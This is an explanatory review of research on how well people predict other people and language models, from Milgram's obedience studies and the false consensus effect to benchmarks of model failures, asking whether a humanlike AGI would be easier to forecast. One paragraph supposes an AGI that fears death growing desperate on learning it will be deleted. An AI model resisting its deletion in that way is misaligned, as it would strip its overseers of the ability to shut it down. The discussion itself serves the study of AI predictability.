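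For adults, Saxe cited a study in which husbands and wives rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriages, and predicted each other's ratings. They took credit and blame about equally, but each expected the other to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. In other cases, people expect others to be more rational than they are. Saxe argued that anyone who attributes these errors to wrong inputs must also explain why the inputs are wrong in these particular directions.

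*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) argues that predictors often fail to simulate other people's biases because they are calmer than the people they are predicting. Its main example is Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment. An experimenter told 40 participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 continued to the highest level. Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people out of a hundred would go that far, and none said more than three.

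The students were reflecting quietly on a written description, while many of the participants were sweating as the experimenter kept telling them to continue, and 14 of the participants laughed nervously. Short and Riggs infer that the students did not feel the pressure to conform and therefore left it out of their simulations. They describe this as a version of the wrong-inputs defence, but much of it is a case of the imagination gap, because a student could know that the experimenter was insistent and still not feel what his insistence would do to her.

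Short and Riggs's explanation faces a difficulty that Stich and Nichols had already raised in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995). In an experiment by Günter Bierbrauer, observers watched an exact re-enactment of one participant obeying to the end, and some played the participant's part themselves. They still greatly underestimated how many other people would obey. Short and Riggs could correctly reply that acting a part is not the same as being under real pressure. But Stich and Nichols had complained that imagined inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so a defender can explain away any failure. They wanted simulation theorists to specify in advance which differences matter.

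Short and Riggs explain the beads without any false rule. To take the adult's point of view, the child tells herself to ignore that the bead is green. This also stops her from answering "green", which leaves red. The explanation is plausible, though they did not test it experimentally. Their account of the married couples is less convincing. They suggest that people overestimate their part in both good and bad events because they remember their own actions more easily than their partner's, and that predictors fail to simulate this. But when researchers asked undergraduates to explain similar predictions, 83% said for at least one activity that people would answer in a way that made themselves look good. That is a general belief about how people work, which is what Saxe said predictors use.

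The dispute has moved towards a compromise. Saxe allowed that a person's theory of mind might choose the inputs for a simulation and correct its results. She also reported that Nichols and Stich partly changed their minds in 2003. They now thought that people probably simulate where their predictions are usually accurate, as with the conclusions others will draw, and use theory where their predictions are often wrong, as with biased decisions. Saxe disagreed, because a theory that takes shortcuts can also be right most of the time.

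For the argument about AGI, the size of the mistakes matters more than which side of the dispute is right. Milgram's students underestimated obedience by at least 62 percentage points, even though they were predicting other humans, who shared their architecture and innate drives. People predict much better in ordinary situations, but the case for a humanlike AGI depends largely on unusual ones.

### Predicting people without a human brain

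Some machines predict human choices well without sharing the brain's architecture. One is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur had to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

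Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose records they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama did and, in almost every experiment, better than the specialised mathematical models psychologists had built for the task. It still did well when they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, and gave it logic problems of a kind missing from its training.

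Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. In some of these tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied mostly on patterns in the records rather than on what the task was.

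*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) reports a problem that matters more for forecasting. In the original tests, Centaur received a real person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. When it completed whole experiments by itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from that of real participants. A forecaster predicting an agent's behaviour over the next month cannot see each day's choices before predicting the following day's.

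These criticisms are mostly about whether Centaur explains human thought. It still predicts people's next choices well, so good predictions don't require a shared architecture. Centaur instead learned from an enormous record of the behaviour it was predicting, on top of the human writing in Llama's original training. Developers could collect a similar record of an AGI's behaviour and train a predictor on it, whether or not the AGI was humanlike. But the test with altered instructions suggests that such a predictor may be unreliable in situations the record doesn't cover.

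### Machines that predict others from their own case

Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a program that plays simple games in pairs benefits from using itself as a model of the other player. In one game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of three colours. Each player has its own target colour and does not know its partner's, but both score best if they collect the two target colours and leave the third alone.

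Each player has a policy, a network that takes in the state of the game, the player's own goal and its guess about the partner's goal, and gives a probability for each possible move. The player works out the partner's goal as follows:

1. It starts with a guess, g, about the partner's goal.
2. It watches the partner make a move, a.
3. It runs its own policy from the partner's position, as if g were its own goal, and finds the probability that it would have made move a itself.
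4. It adjusts g to make that probability higher, while leaving the policy unchanged.
5. It uses the new g to choose its own next move, and repeats the process as the game continues.

If the partner walks past a red coin to reach a blue one, the player finds that it would rarely do that itself if its goal were red, so it shifts its guess about the partner's goal towards blue. Between games, ordinary reinforcement learning improves the player's policy. Raileanu and colleagues found that players learned to play better by using these estimates in three games, some cooperative and some competitive.

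This is nearly pure simulation, under ideal conditions. The two players had learned in the same way, so their minds were similar. There was no imagination gap, because the network does the same calculation whether the goal is its own or its partner's. Only the inputs were uncertain, and the coin game had just three colours to choose from, whereas a person trying to infer what an AGI wanted would have no such list.

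In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can predict itself better than an outsider can. They gave a model a prompt and asked about the answer it would have produced, such as what the second character would be or whether it would favour a short-term option. They trained the model on questions like these about its own behaviour, and trained a second, more capable model to predict the first from the same records. If behaviour were the only useful evidence, the second model should have predicted the first at least as well as the first predicted itself.

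Llama 3 predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, was right about Llama only 31.8% of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself tended to change too. The advantage in self-prediction appeared only on simple tasks, not when the model had to predict something about a longer piece of writing, such as a story.

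Llama was wrong about half the time, even though it was predicting itself and had the exact prompt. There was no difference between the minds and no input error, so all of its error came from the imagination gap. A language model answering a question about what it would write is doing a different task from writing it, just as a student imagining that they own a mug is in a different situation from one who owns it.

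Later results are mixed. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues had not trained the models to describe themselves, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models to do this and found that they generally learned to explain their own internal workings better than other models could, even more capable ones.

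Llama and GPT-4o are the same broad type of language model, so Llama's advantage must have come from something more specific than its general design. Llama had the trained weights of the model it was predicting. The experiment did not include a predictor with a completely different architecture, so it cannot show how much a shared design helps by itself. A person predicting a humanlike AGI would be closer to GPT-4o's position than to Llama's, because she would share the AGI's general way of learning but not what it had learned.

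## How well do people predict other people?

Besides learning in the same way, Maya and Tom have the same innate drives and similar bodies, and both grew up among people. A humanlike AGI is unlikely to be easier to simulate than another person, so people's record at predicting one another is roughly the best that the method could achieve. That record doesn't measure simulation alone, because most of the people in these studies could also use theory.

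### The shock machine

Milgram's obedience experiment is still the best-known test of whether people can predict behaviour in a situation they have never encountered. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers and engineers, for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and Milgram's accomplice the "learner". The teacher had to give a shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases to keep him going, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

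On average, the Yale students described earlier expected 1.2% of people to reach 450 volts, but 65% did. Milgram's colleagues thought that few if any would go beyond the switches marked "Very Strong Shock", but all 40 participants did. Psychiatrists did no better when Milgram later asked 40 of them about a version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. They expected most people to stop there and only about one in a thousand to reach the end. The Open University reports that members of the public expected people to stop at around 140 volts, but the actual average was 368.

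Milgram also asked 110 people what they would do themselves, and all of them expected to break off at some point. This suggests that the forecasts went wrong because people imagined being in the laboratory, felt themselves refuse, and expected others to refuse too. It was reasonable to assume that others would act like them, but they had mispredicted their own behavior.

Gina Perry, a psychologist who went through Milgram's archive, later reported that the experimenter often departed from his script to keep people going, and that many participants had suspected the shocks were fake. Milgram had written that nearly all of them were convinced the shocks were real, and on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 on a 14-point scale. If Perry is right, some of the forecasters' error came from their inputs, because they were imagining people who believed what the experimenter told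 them.

Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of his 40 participants in the basic version, 70% were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent. Burger confirmed that most people go further than the psychiatrists expected, but he could not confirm how many would continue to the maximum voltage.

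The result also depended heavily on details. Milgram ran 24 versions, according to the Dublin Review of Books, and in one that involved a group, 37 out of 40 people went to 450 volts. In another, two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and nobody went that far. Someone forecasting both results by simulation would have to imagine each version vividly enough to feel the difference between one insistent experimenter and two who disagree.

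### Other people's thoughts and opinions

Most predictions are about less dramatic things, such as what a friend is thinking. The psychologist William Ickes developed the method used in the cancer-care study described earlier. In his experiments, a hidden camera filmed two people talking. Each then watched the recording and noted what they had been thinking or feeling at particular moments, and the other tried to guess it. Strangers scored about 20% of the available points and close friends or married couples about 35%. Hardly anyone scored above 60%.

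These scores are much lower than the 53% and 56% in the cancer study, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Schroeder warns in *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life* that how accurate people seem depends on what researchers compare their guesses with and how they calculate the score. Comparing two groups that took the same test is more informative.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) made many such comparisons in *Perspective Mistaking*. They first described tests of this kind to 336 online workers, and 68% predicted that people would do better if they imagined themselves in the other person's position. They then ran 25 experiments to test that prediction.

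The first 15 experiments used strangers. In most of them, participants looked at photographs or short videos and judged what someone was feeling, or whether a smile was genuine. The researchers asked one group to imagine being the person they were looking at, and gave another group no special instructions. The group asked to imagine being the other person took longer and did slightly worse overall. In a test with 24 photographs of faces, for example, they averaged 19.1 correct answers, compared with 19.8 for the other group. When participants watched ten videos and judged whether the speaker was lying, both groups averaged just under five correct answers, about the same as guessing.

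In the next nine experiments, couples or recently introduced strangers predicted each other's tastes and opinions. Trying to take the other person's perspective did not help here either, and on one of three measures it made people slightly less accurate. How well the two people knew each other mattered more. In one experiment, people used whatever method they liked to predict answers to 21 opinion statements. The correlation between their predictions and the real answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. A stranger's mind has the same architecture as a partner's, so the difference must have come from what people knew about the person.

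One of the nine experiments came close to directly comparing simulation with theory-based prediction. Eyal and colleagues asked some people to imagine what they would like if they were their partner, and others to recall what their partner had done and said. The people who imagined being their partner did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The table gives the average number of predictions that exactly matched the partner's answers on a seven-point scale.

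| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking nearly doubled the number of exact matches, even though people heard only spoken answers and had to turn them into numbers. People who asked about one half of the statements improved only on that half. People who imagined a day as their partner had fewer exact matches than those who did nothing in particular, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their predictions were, however, significantly further from the real answers on average.

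Everyone was far too confident, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, similarly concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. So a developer's confidence that she understands an AGI is weak evidence that she does.

These experiments are a weaker test of simulation than they might seem. The people without instructions were probably already simulating when it came naturally, so the experiments mainly tested whether trying harder helps. In many of the tests, people had to recognise an emotion or a lie, whereas the argument about AGI concerns predicting choices. Imagining a husband's typical day may also bring to mind little that helps predict whether he would like to live in Paris.

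Asking people has limits too. It works for opinions they already hold and are willing to share, but it would not have helped Milgram's forecasters. If they had asked the 40 men beforehand, the men would probably have said they would refuse.

### Being in a different state

Short and Riggs blame the poor forecasts of obedience on a mismatch between calm forecasters and participants under pressure. Similar mismatches cause mistakes in much more ordinary circumstances. The last section described students who did not foresee how attached they would become to a mug. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein (2000) studied the same kind of prediction about other people. In two experiments, owners and potential buyers each overestimated how closely the other side's valuation of an object matched their own. In two more, this mistake reduced people's earnings in a market. In a fifth, the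 mistake came partly from people's wrong beliefs about what they would do in the other role. Milgram's forecasters seem to have misjudged themselves in the same way.

Bodily states have a similar effect. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to think about hikers lost in the woods without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. Both groups read the same story, but the thirsty people included their own thirst when they simulated the hikers.

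When people misjudge pain, they usually underestimate it. Schroeder cites Loran Nordgren and colleagues, who found this for both physical pain and the pain of social rejection. In one of their experiments, people with an arm in ice water rated exposure to cold as more painful than comfortable people did. Having had an arm in the water ten minutes earlier made little difference. So even a recent memory of a state may be a poor substitute for being in it.

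This affects the argument about AGI even if the machine has every human drive, because two minds with the same drives can be in different states at the same moment. Suppose an AGI with a humanlike fear of death learns that its developers will delete it in an hour. The engineer trying to predict its reaction also fears death, but she is sitting safely at her desk and her fear is not active. She will probably underestimate how desperate the AGI is.

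### One's own choice as evidence

Milgram's forecasters assumed that other people would act as they imagined they would themselves. Psychologists usually treat this habit as a bias. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks a shopper what he thinks of it, then reveals that he has filmed the answer and asks to use it in a commercial. Students who said they would agree expected 76% of their peers to agree, while those who said they would refuse expected 57% to do so.

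The researchers then gave 80 students a real choice, asking them to walk around the campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". 48 students agreed and 32 refused. Averaged across the two signs, those who agreed estimated that 62% of others would agree, close to the actual 60%, while those who refused estimated 33%, which was far too low. But both groups misjudged each individual sign. For "Eat at Joe's", 70% agreed, more than either group expected. For "Repent", 50% agreed, while those who agreed had expected 64% and those who refused had expected 23%.

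The false consensus effect is one of the most firmly established findings in the field. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated two of the stories with more than 7,000 people each. In the supermarket story, people who chose the first option thought that 69% of others would choose it, and the rest thought that 43% would. In a story about a traffic fine, the figures were 72% and 49%. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) describes an earlier analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall. It also describes two recent studies on politics. A 2024 study found that lobbyists and journalists think public opinion is closer to their own views than it is. In 2025, Steiner and colleagues found that populist attitudes are more common among people who overestimate support for their political views.

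The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to the word "false" in "false consensus effect", because a person's own choice is evidence of how people choose. Dawes (1999) pointed out that people can infer how common something is from a single case, and that psychologists call this a false consensus effect only when the case is oneself.

Let p be the share of people in some group who would choose option A. Someone with no idea what p is can treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes her estimate one half. She then discovers that she would choose A herself. She was more likely to discover this if p is high than if it is low, so she should now weight each value of p in proportion to p. For the weights to total 1, the weight has to be 2p. Her new estimate is the average of p under these weights:

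∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

She should therefore think it 2/3 likely that another member of the group will choose A. By the same reasoning, someone who would choose B should put the chance of A at 1/3. Both have reasoned correctly, yet their estimates differ by 33 percentage points. The difference was 29 points in the experiment with the signs, and 26 and 24 points in the two large replications. So a difference of this size does not by itself prove that anyone has made a mistake.

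But most people know more than this about others, and the more they know, the less their own choice should count. Suppose she also learns that 20 other people, picked at random, all chose A. If she would choose A too, the same method gives an estimate of 22/23, or 96%. If she would choose B, it gives 21/23, or 91%. Her own choice should now change her estimate by only about four percentage points.

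Krueger (1994) tested whether people discount their own responses in this way and found that they discount them too little. Their estimates still showed the bias when they knew the unanimous answers of 20 others. In another experiment, their own response to a statement affected their estimates more than another person's response did, although each is a single observation. Explaining the bias to people didn't remove it either. Projection can be sensible, as Dawes argued, but people project more than his argument justifies.

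### When two people are interchangeable

The figure of 2/3 assumes that Maya and Tom are interchangeable for the purpose of the choice, since otherwise she couldn't use her own choice as evidence about him. Being interchangeable means that, before she knows what either of them would choose, she has no reason to think one more likely than the other to choose A, and that she would learn as much about Tom from her own choice as from any other group member's. They probably are interchangeable when the choice is whether to accept a glass of water on a hot day, but they are not when it is whether to go to a party and she knows that Tom is more sociable than she is.

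Someone who is predicting an AGI may not know whether the two of them are interchangeable. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that they are, and that otherwise she would have no idea what the AGI would choose. If she would choose A, her forecast that the AGI will choose A is

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/2

If she is sure that they are interchangeable (q = 1), this gives 67%. If she thinks it as likely as not (q = 0.5), it gives 58%. If she is sure that they aren't (q = 0), it gives 50%, the same as if she hadn't consulted herself. A shared architecture would justify a higher q, and shared drives would justify an even higher one. Neither would justify a q of 1, because even two people with the same drives can have learned to want different things.

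She also has to be right about her own choice. All 110 people Milgram asked predicted that they would refuse. If the original results apply to them, most would have obeyed, so their predictions about themselves misled them about other people.

People who are very alike can sometimes predict each other better by projecting more. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which Stephen Hoch found that married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own answers. The couples Eyal and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. The correlation between predictors' own opinions and their predictions was 0.35 among those given no special instructions and 0.53 among those who had asked their partner about every statement. Those who asked had learned their partners' views, which were closer to their own than the other predictors assumed.

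Hoch's result also helps to explain why taking a partner's perspective did so little good. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people who did so relied less on their own opinions but found little better to use instead. The correlation between their predictions and their own opinions fell from 0.57 to 0.37. They got slightly more answers exactly right, 6.0 out of 21 compared with 4.9, but on average their predictions were hardly any closer to the real answers.

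Projection is most likely to mislead people when they know something that the other person doesn't. Schroeder describes an experiment in which adults and children followed another person's instructions to move objects around a set of boxes, some of which that person couldn't see into. When the person asked for "the smallest truck", 51% of the children and 21% of the adults reached for a tiny truck that only they could see. The adults surely understood that people can't see through the back of a box, but they didn't always apply that knowledge. A developer who knows that a situation is only a test could make the same mistake when predicting an AGI that has no way of knowing this.

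### Choosing whom to simulate

Daniel Ames found in 2004 that people project more onto someone who seems similar to them, and rely more on stereotypes when the person seems different. In a brain-scan study published in 2006, Jason Mitchell, Neil Macrae and Mahzarin Banaji asked people to judge the opinions of two strangers, one liberal and one conservative. Judging the stranger more like themselves produced more activity in a lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, while judging the other produced more in an upper part. The lower part is also active when people think about themselves, which fits the idea that they use themselves as a model for people like them. This evidence is indirect, because the lower part also does other things.

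Switching methods like this is sensible if people can tell who is similar to them. But they have to judge similarity from traits they can observe, such as politics, accent or sense of humour, which may have little to do with the choice they are trying to predict. Maya might simulate a stranger because he laughs at the same jokes, and be wrong about whether he will repay a loan. People would be tempted to simulate an AGI that talked like a friend for the same reason, whatever its drives were.

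### Asking someone who has been there

People can also predict someone's reaction by finding out how somebody else reacted to the same thing. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested this by asking people to predict their own feelings. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes his first experiment, in which 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some of the women predicted how much they would enjoy it from the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others predicted it only from how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their average error was half as large.

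The experiment included only 25 predictions, according to the abstract of Gilbert (2009), *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. But a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, gave a similar result. In both, people wrongly expected information about the event itself to be more useful. A later paper, *Predicting what we will like*, reports that a stranger can be as good a guide as a friend.

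The women with the photograph had to simulate a date, so they could leave out something important or imagine a better conversation than the one they got. The others had the result of another woman's real date, so they didn't have to imagine one. Their only remaining source of error was the difference between her taste and their own.

Gilbert thinks this difference is usually small. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he guesses that if two random people each ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. This is a thought experiment, and much of the overlap would come from easy comparisons, such as between a weekend in Paris and a blow to the head. The method does badly where people's reactions vary widely. The magazine's example is asking someone for their favourite number.

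The same method could work for an AGI, and it might work better than it does for people. Developers could run a second copy of the system, put it in the situation that worries them, and watch what it did. The copy would have the same drives and learned wants, so it would match the original far more closely than one student matches another. But developers would have to stage the situation convincingly, which is hard if they want to know what the AGI would do with real power. The method doesn't require the AGI to be humanlike, since a copy of any system resembles the original.

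## How often do people misjudge what language models will do?

People also misjudge one another, so their mistakes about language models support the case for a humanlike AGI only if those mistakes are larger or more dangerous than the ones they make about people. Most of the evidence is about how well people predict a model's abilities and failures, such as whether it will get a maths question right. Far fewer studies have measured how well people predict a model's choices, such as whether it would tell its user about a serious mistake it had made, although these choices matter more for safety.

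### Judging a model by one answer

Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to be able to do school arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. It takes a question the person has seen the model answer, whether the answer was right, and a new question, and gives how likely the person thinks the model is to get the new question right.

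The researchers ran an online survey in which respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. People did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change it.

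They then used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in eight real models after seeing one answer from each. If people gave a model a probability b of answering correctly, it earned b points when it was right and α(1 − b) points when it was wrong. α sets how much mistakes count. It is 1 for a user who relies on a model whenever she is at least 50% sure of it, and 99 for a user who has to be 99% sure. The researchers scaled the totals to between 0 and 1.

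GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score for the 50% user (0.569) and the worst for the 99% user (0.379). This is because people see a more capable model give more right answers, which makes them more confident in it generally, including on questions it will get wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who has seen it do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all of mathematics, and may end up with more wrong answers than if she had used a model that could only do arithmetic.

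The reversal was small, however. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score roughly measures how much people doubted the model on those questions. The scores imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model that had the best score. The researchers also calculated users' behavior from these estimates rather than observing anyone relying on a model. All eight models are now several generations old, so the ranking is out of date, but a better model could still cause overconfidence in the same way.

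### What is hard for people

Maya assumes that if Tom can solve a hard algebra problem, he can solve an easy one, and she doubts he can solve the hard one if he gets the easy one wrong. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason about a language model in the same way. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test by the percentage of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but how difficult people found a problem had no relation to whether ChatGPT solved it.

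The researchers then paid 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve particular problems, and 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would. For every ten-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, the forecasts of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The forecasters seem to have realised that human difficulty was a poorer guide to ChatGPT's performance, but they still relied on it even though it did not predict that performance at all.

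Difficulty is the percentage of people who fail, so perfect forecasts for a random person would have fallen by ten points, not 6.5. Perfect forecasts for ChatGPT would have stayed roughly flat. The forecasters therefore relied too little on difficulty when predicting people and too much when predicting ChatGPT. The two errors were about the same size, so these slopes don't show that the forecasters were better at predicting people.

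Vafa and colleagues compared people and AI systems more directly, using questions about chemistry and logic. They told respondents that the answers came from both, but not which was which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, they were correct more often if it came from a person. The same was true when they were confident that it would be wrong. Respondents could not have relied on prejudices about AI, because the answers had no labels. This is fairly good evidence that one human answer is a better guide to the next than one model answer is, but the test was small, with two kinds of question, 585 pairs, and human answers from only 15 people.

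How hard people find a question can help predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied several families of models and found that questions people find easy are also easier for the models. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not make them reliable on any range of easy questions. A user who simulates answering a question herself, and finds it easy, learns something about the model's chances but cannot safely skip checking its answer.

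### Would humanlike processes make failures easier to anticipate?

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that language models fail in surprising ways because they lack some of the mental processes behind the behaviour they learn from. The paper defines cognitive dark matter as brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. One example is metacognition, which includes monitoring one's work and changing course when it goes badly. People do most of this silently, so it leaves little trace in training text.

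Their main example is a chess app. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which a single move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but none could do the whole task reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which the rules don't allow.

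A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces, but would have checked that the puzzles worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept using its failing approach despite repeated feedback from the researchers. It could have checked the positions with a chess library that was already in the app. Mineault and colleagues call such failures "alien", meaning that they are both wrong and hard for people to foresee.

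Some researchers propose training models on what people produce and also on records of how they think, including eye movements, brain activity, and what people say when they think aloud while working. They expect the resulting systems to "fail better, in ways we can understand, anticipate, and correct." If they are right, people could predict more of the systems' failures by simulating them with their own minds.

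The proposal is plausible but still a hypothesis. Mineault and colleagues cite experiments in which training on brain recordings improved models' performance or made them harder to fool. But a model can perform better without its failures becoming easier to foresee, and the paper does not test whether people predict such models any better. The researchers suggest collecting about 500 hours of recordings before anyone pays for a much larger collection.

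### How success falls as tasks get longer

Mineault and colleagues also use statistics to argue that models and people fail differently on long tasks. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. For each model, t₅₀ is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, and t₈₀ is the shorter length it completes 80% of the time. They compare the ratio t₈₀/t₅₀ across models.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of fatal mistakes, and the ratio is

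t₈₀/t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Early models had about this ratio. For models since GPT-4 it has been about 0.2, and Mineault and colleagues put the human figure at 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. They describe all three cases with one formula for the chance of success, which can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/t₅₀)^k)

where k is 1 for a constant rate of mistakes, about 0.68 for recent models and about 0.36 for people. The formula gives these chances of success:

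| Length of task | Constant rate of mistakes | Recent models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of t₅₀ | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| t₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times t₅₀ | 0.1% | 4% | 20% |

Mineault and colleagues think people do better on very long tasks because they notice their mistakes and recover from them. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, t₅₀ rose from four minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. They conclude that models have improved mostly by making fewer mistakes at each step, without becoming much better at recovering from them.

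The human figure is less reliable than the others. Mineault and colleagues calculated it from two results: people completed about half of 90-minute tasks and about a fifth of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points implies that people would also fail one in five tasks that take less than four minutes, but two points are too few to establish that. The human results also combine people with different skills. If some workers can do almost any task and others can do very few, the combined success rate will fall slowly with task length even if nobody recovers from a mistake.

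Even if the figures are right, a low ratio does not make an agent easier to predict. For a task ten times as long as t₅₀, predicting failure from length alone would be right 96% of the time for a recent model and 80% for a person. For a task a tenth as long as t₅₀, predicting success would be right 87% of the time for the model and 74% for the person. By this measure, task length predicts a model's success better than a person's. The ratio also doesn't measure how an agent fails, so it can't show whether the agent's failures are alien.

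### Easy questions, sixteen times

Many of the best-known odd failures come from older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details such as names or layout, and the researchers gave each model every question six times.

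The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used a stricter standard, the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes sixteen right answers. The five best models averaged 86% on this standard, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also gave one question from each group to four people, who answered correctly 91% of the time without tools. Someone who always predicted a correct answer would therefore have been right more often about the best models than about a person. The study doesn't show whether people would have met the stricter standard, because the researchers did not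 ask them the same question repeatedly.

Foreseeing which questions a model will get wrong is much harder. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. People found questions of this kind easiest. They scored 84% on vision and 76% on maths and step-by-step procedures across the full set of candidate questions, while the models scored 83% and 98% on the final questions. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. This pattern may not hold for questions in general, because the researchers had looked for questions that models get wrong. But a user who predicts these models' mistakes from what she finds easy or hard will often expect them on the wrong questions.

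Seeing a model answer similar questions doesn't help much either. In one group of four questions about space, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. The other three questions together had only 11 failures. Someone who had watched a model get those three right would have expected it to get the fourth right too.

Testing the exact question helps more. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across questions, its chance of sixteen right answers in a row would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The actual rate was 92%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. A developer could find those questions by testing, without imagining how the model would answer, if she had thought to include them.

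Some of the old examples of odd failures are therefore out of date, while others still hold. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Now it is mostly small models that slip on simple text procedures. They accounted for 111 of the 132 cases that Kelly and colleagues found. Failures with images have lasted longer. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space as weaknesses. Models still made mistakes on both in November, although the best models made few. Models also still sometimes give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle when someone has changed a crucial detail.

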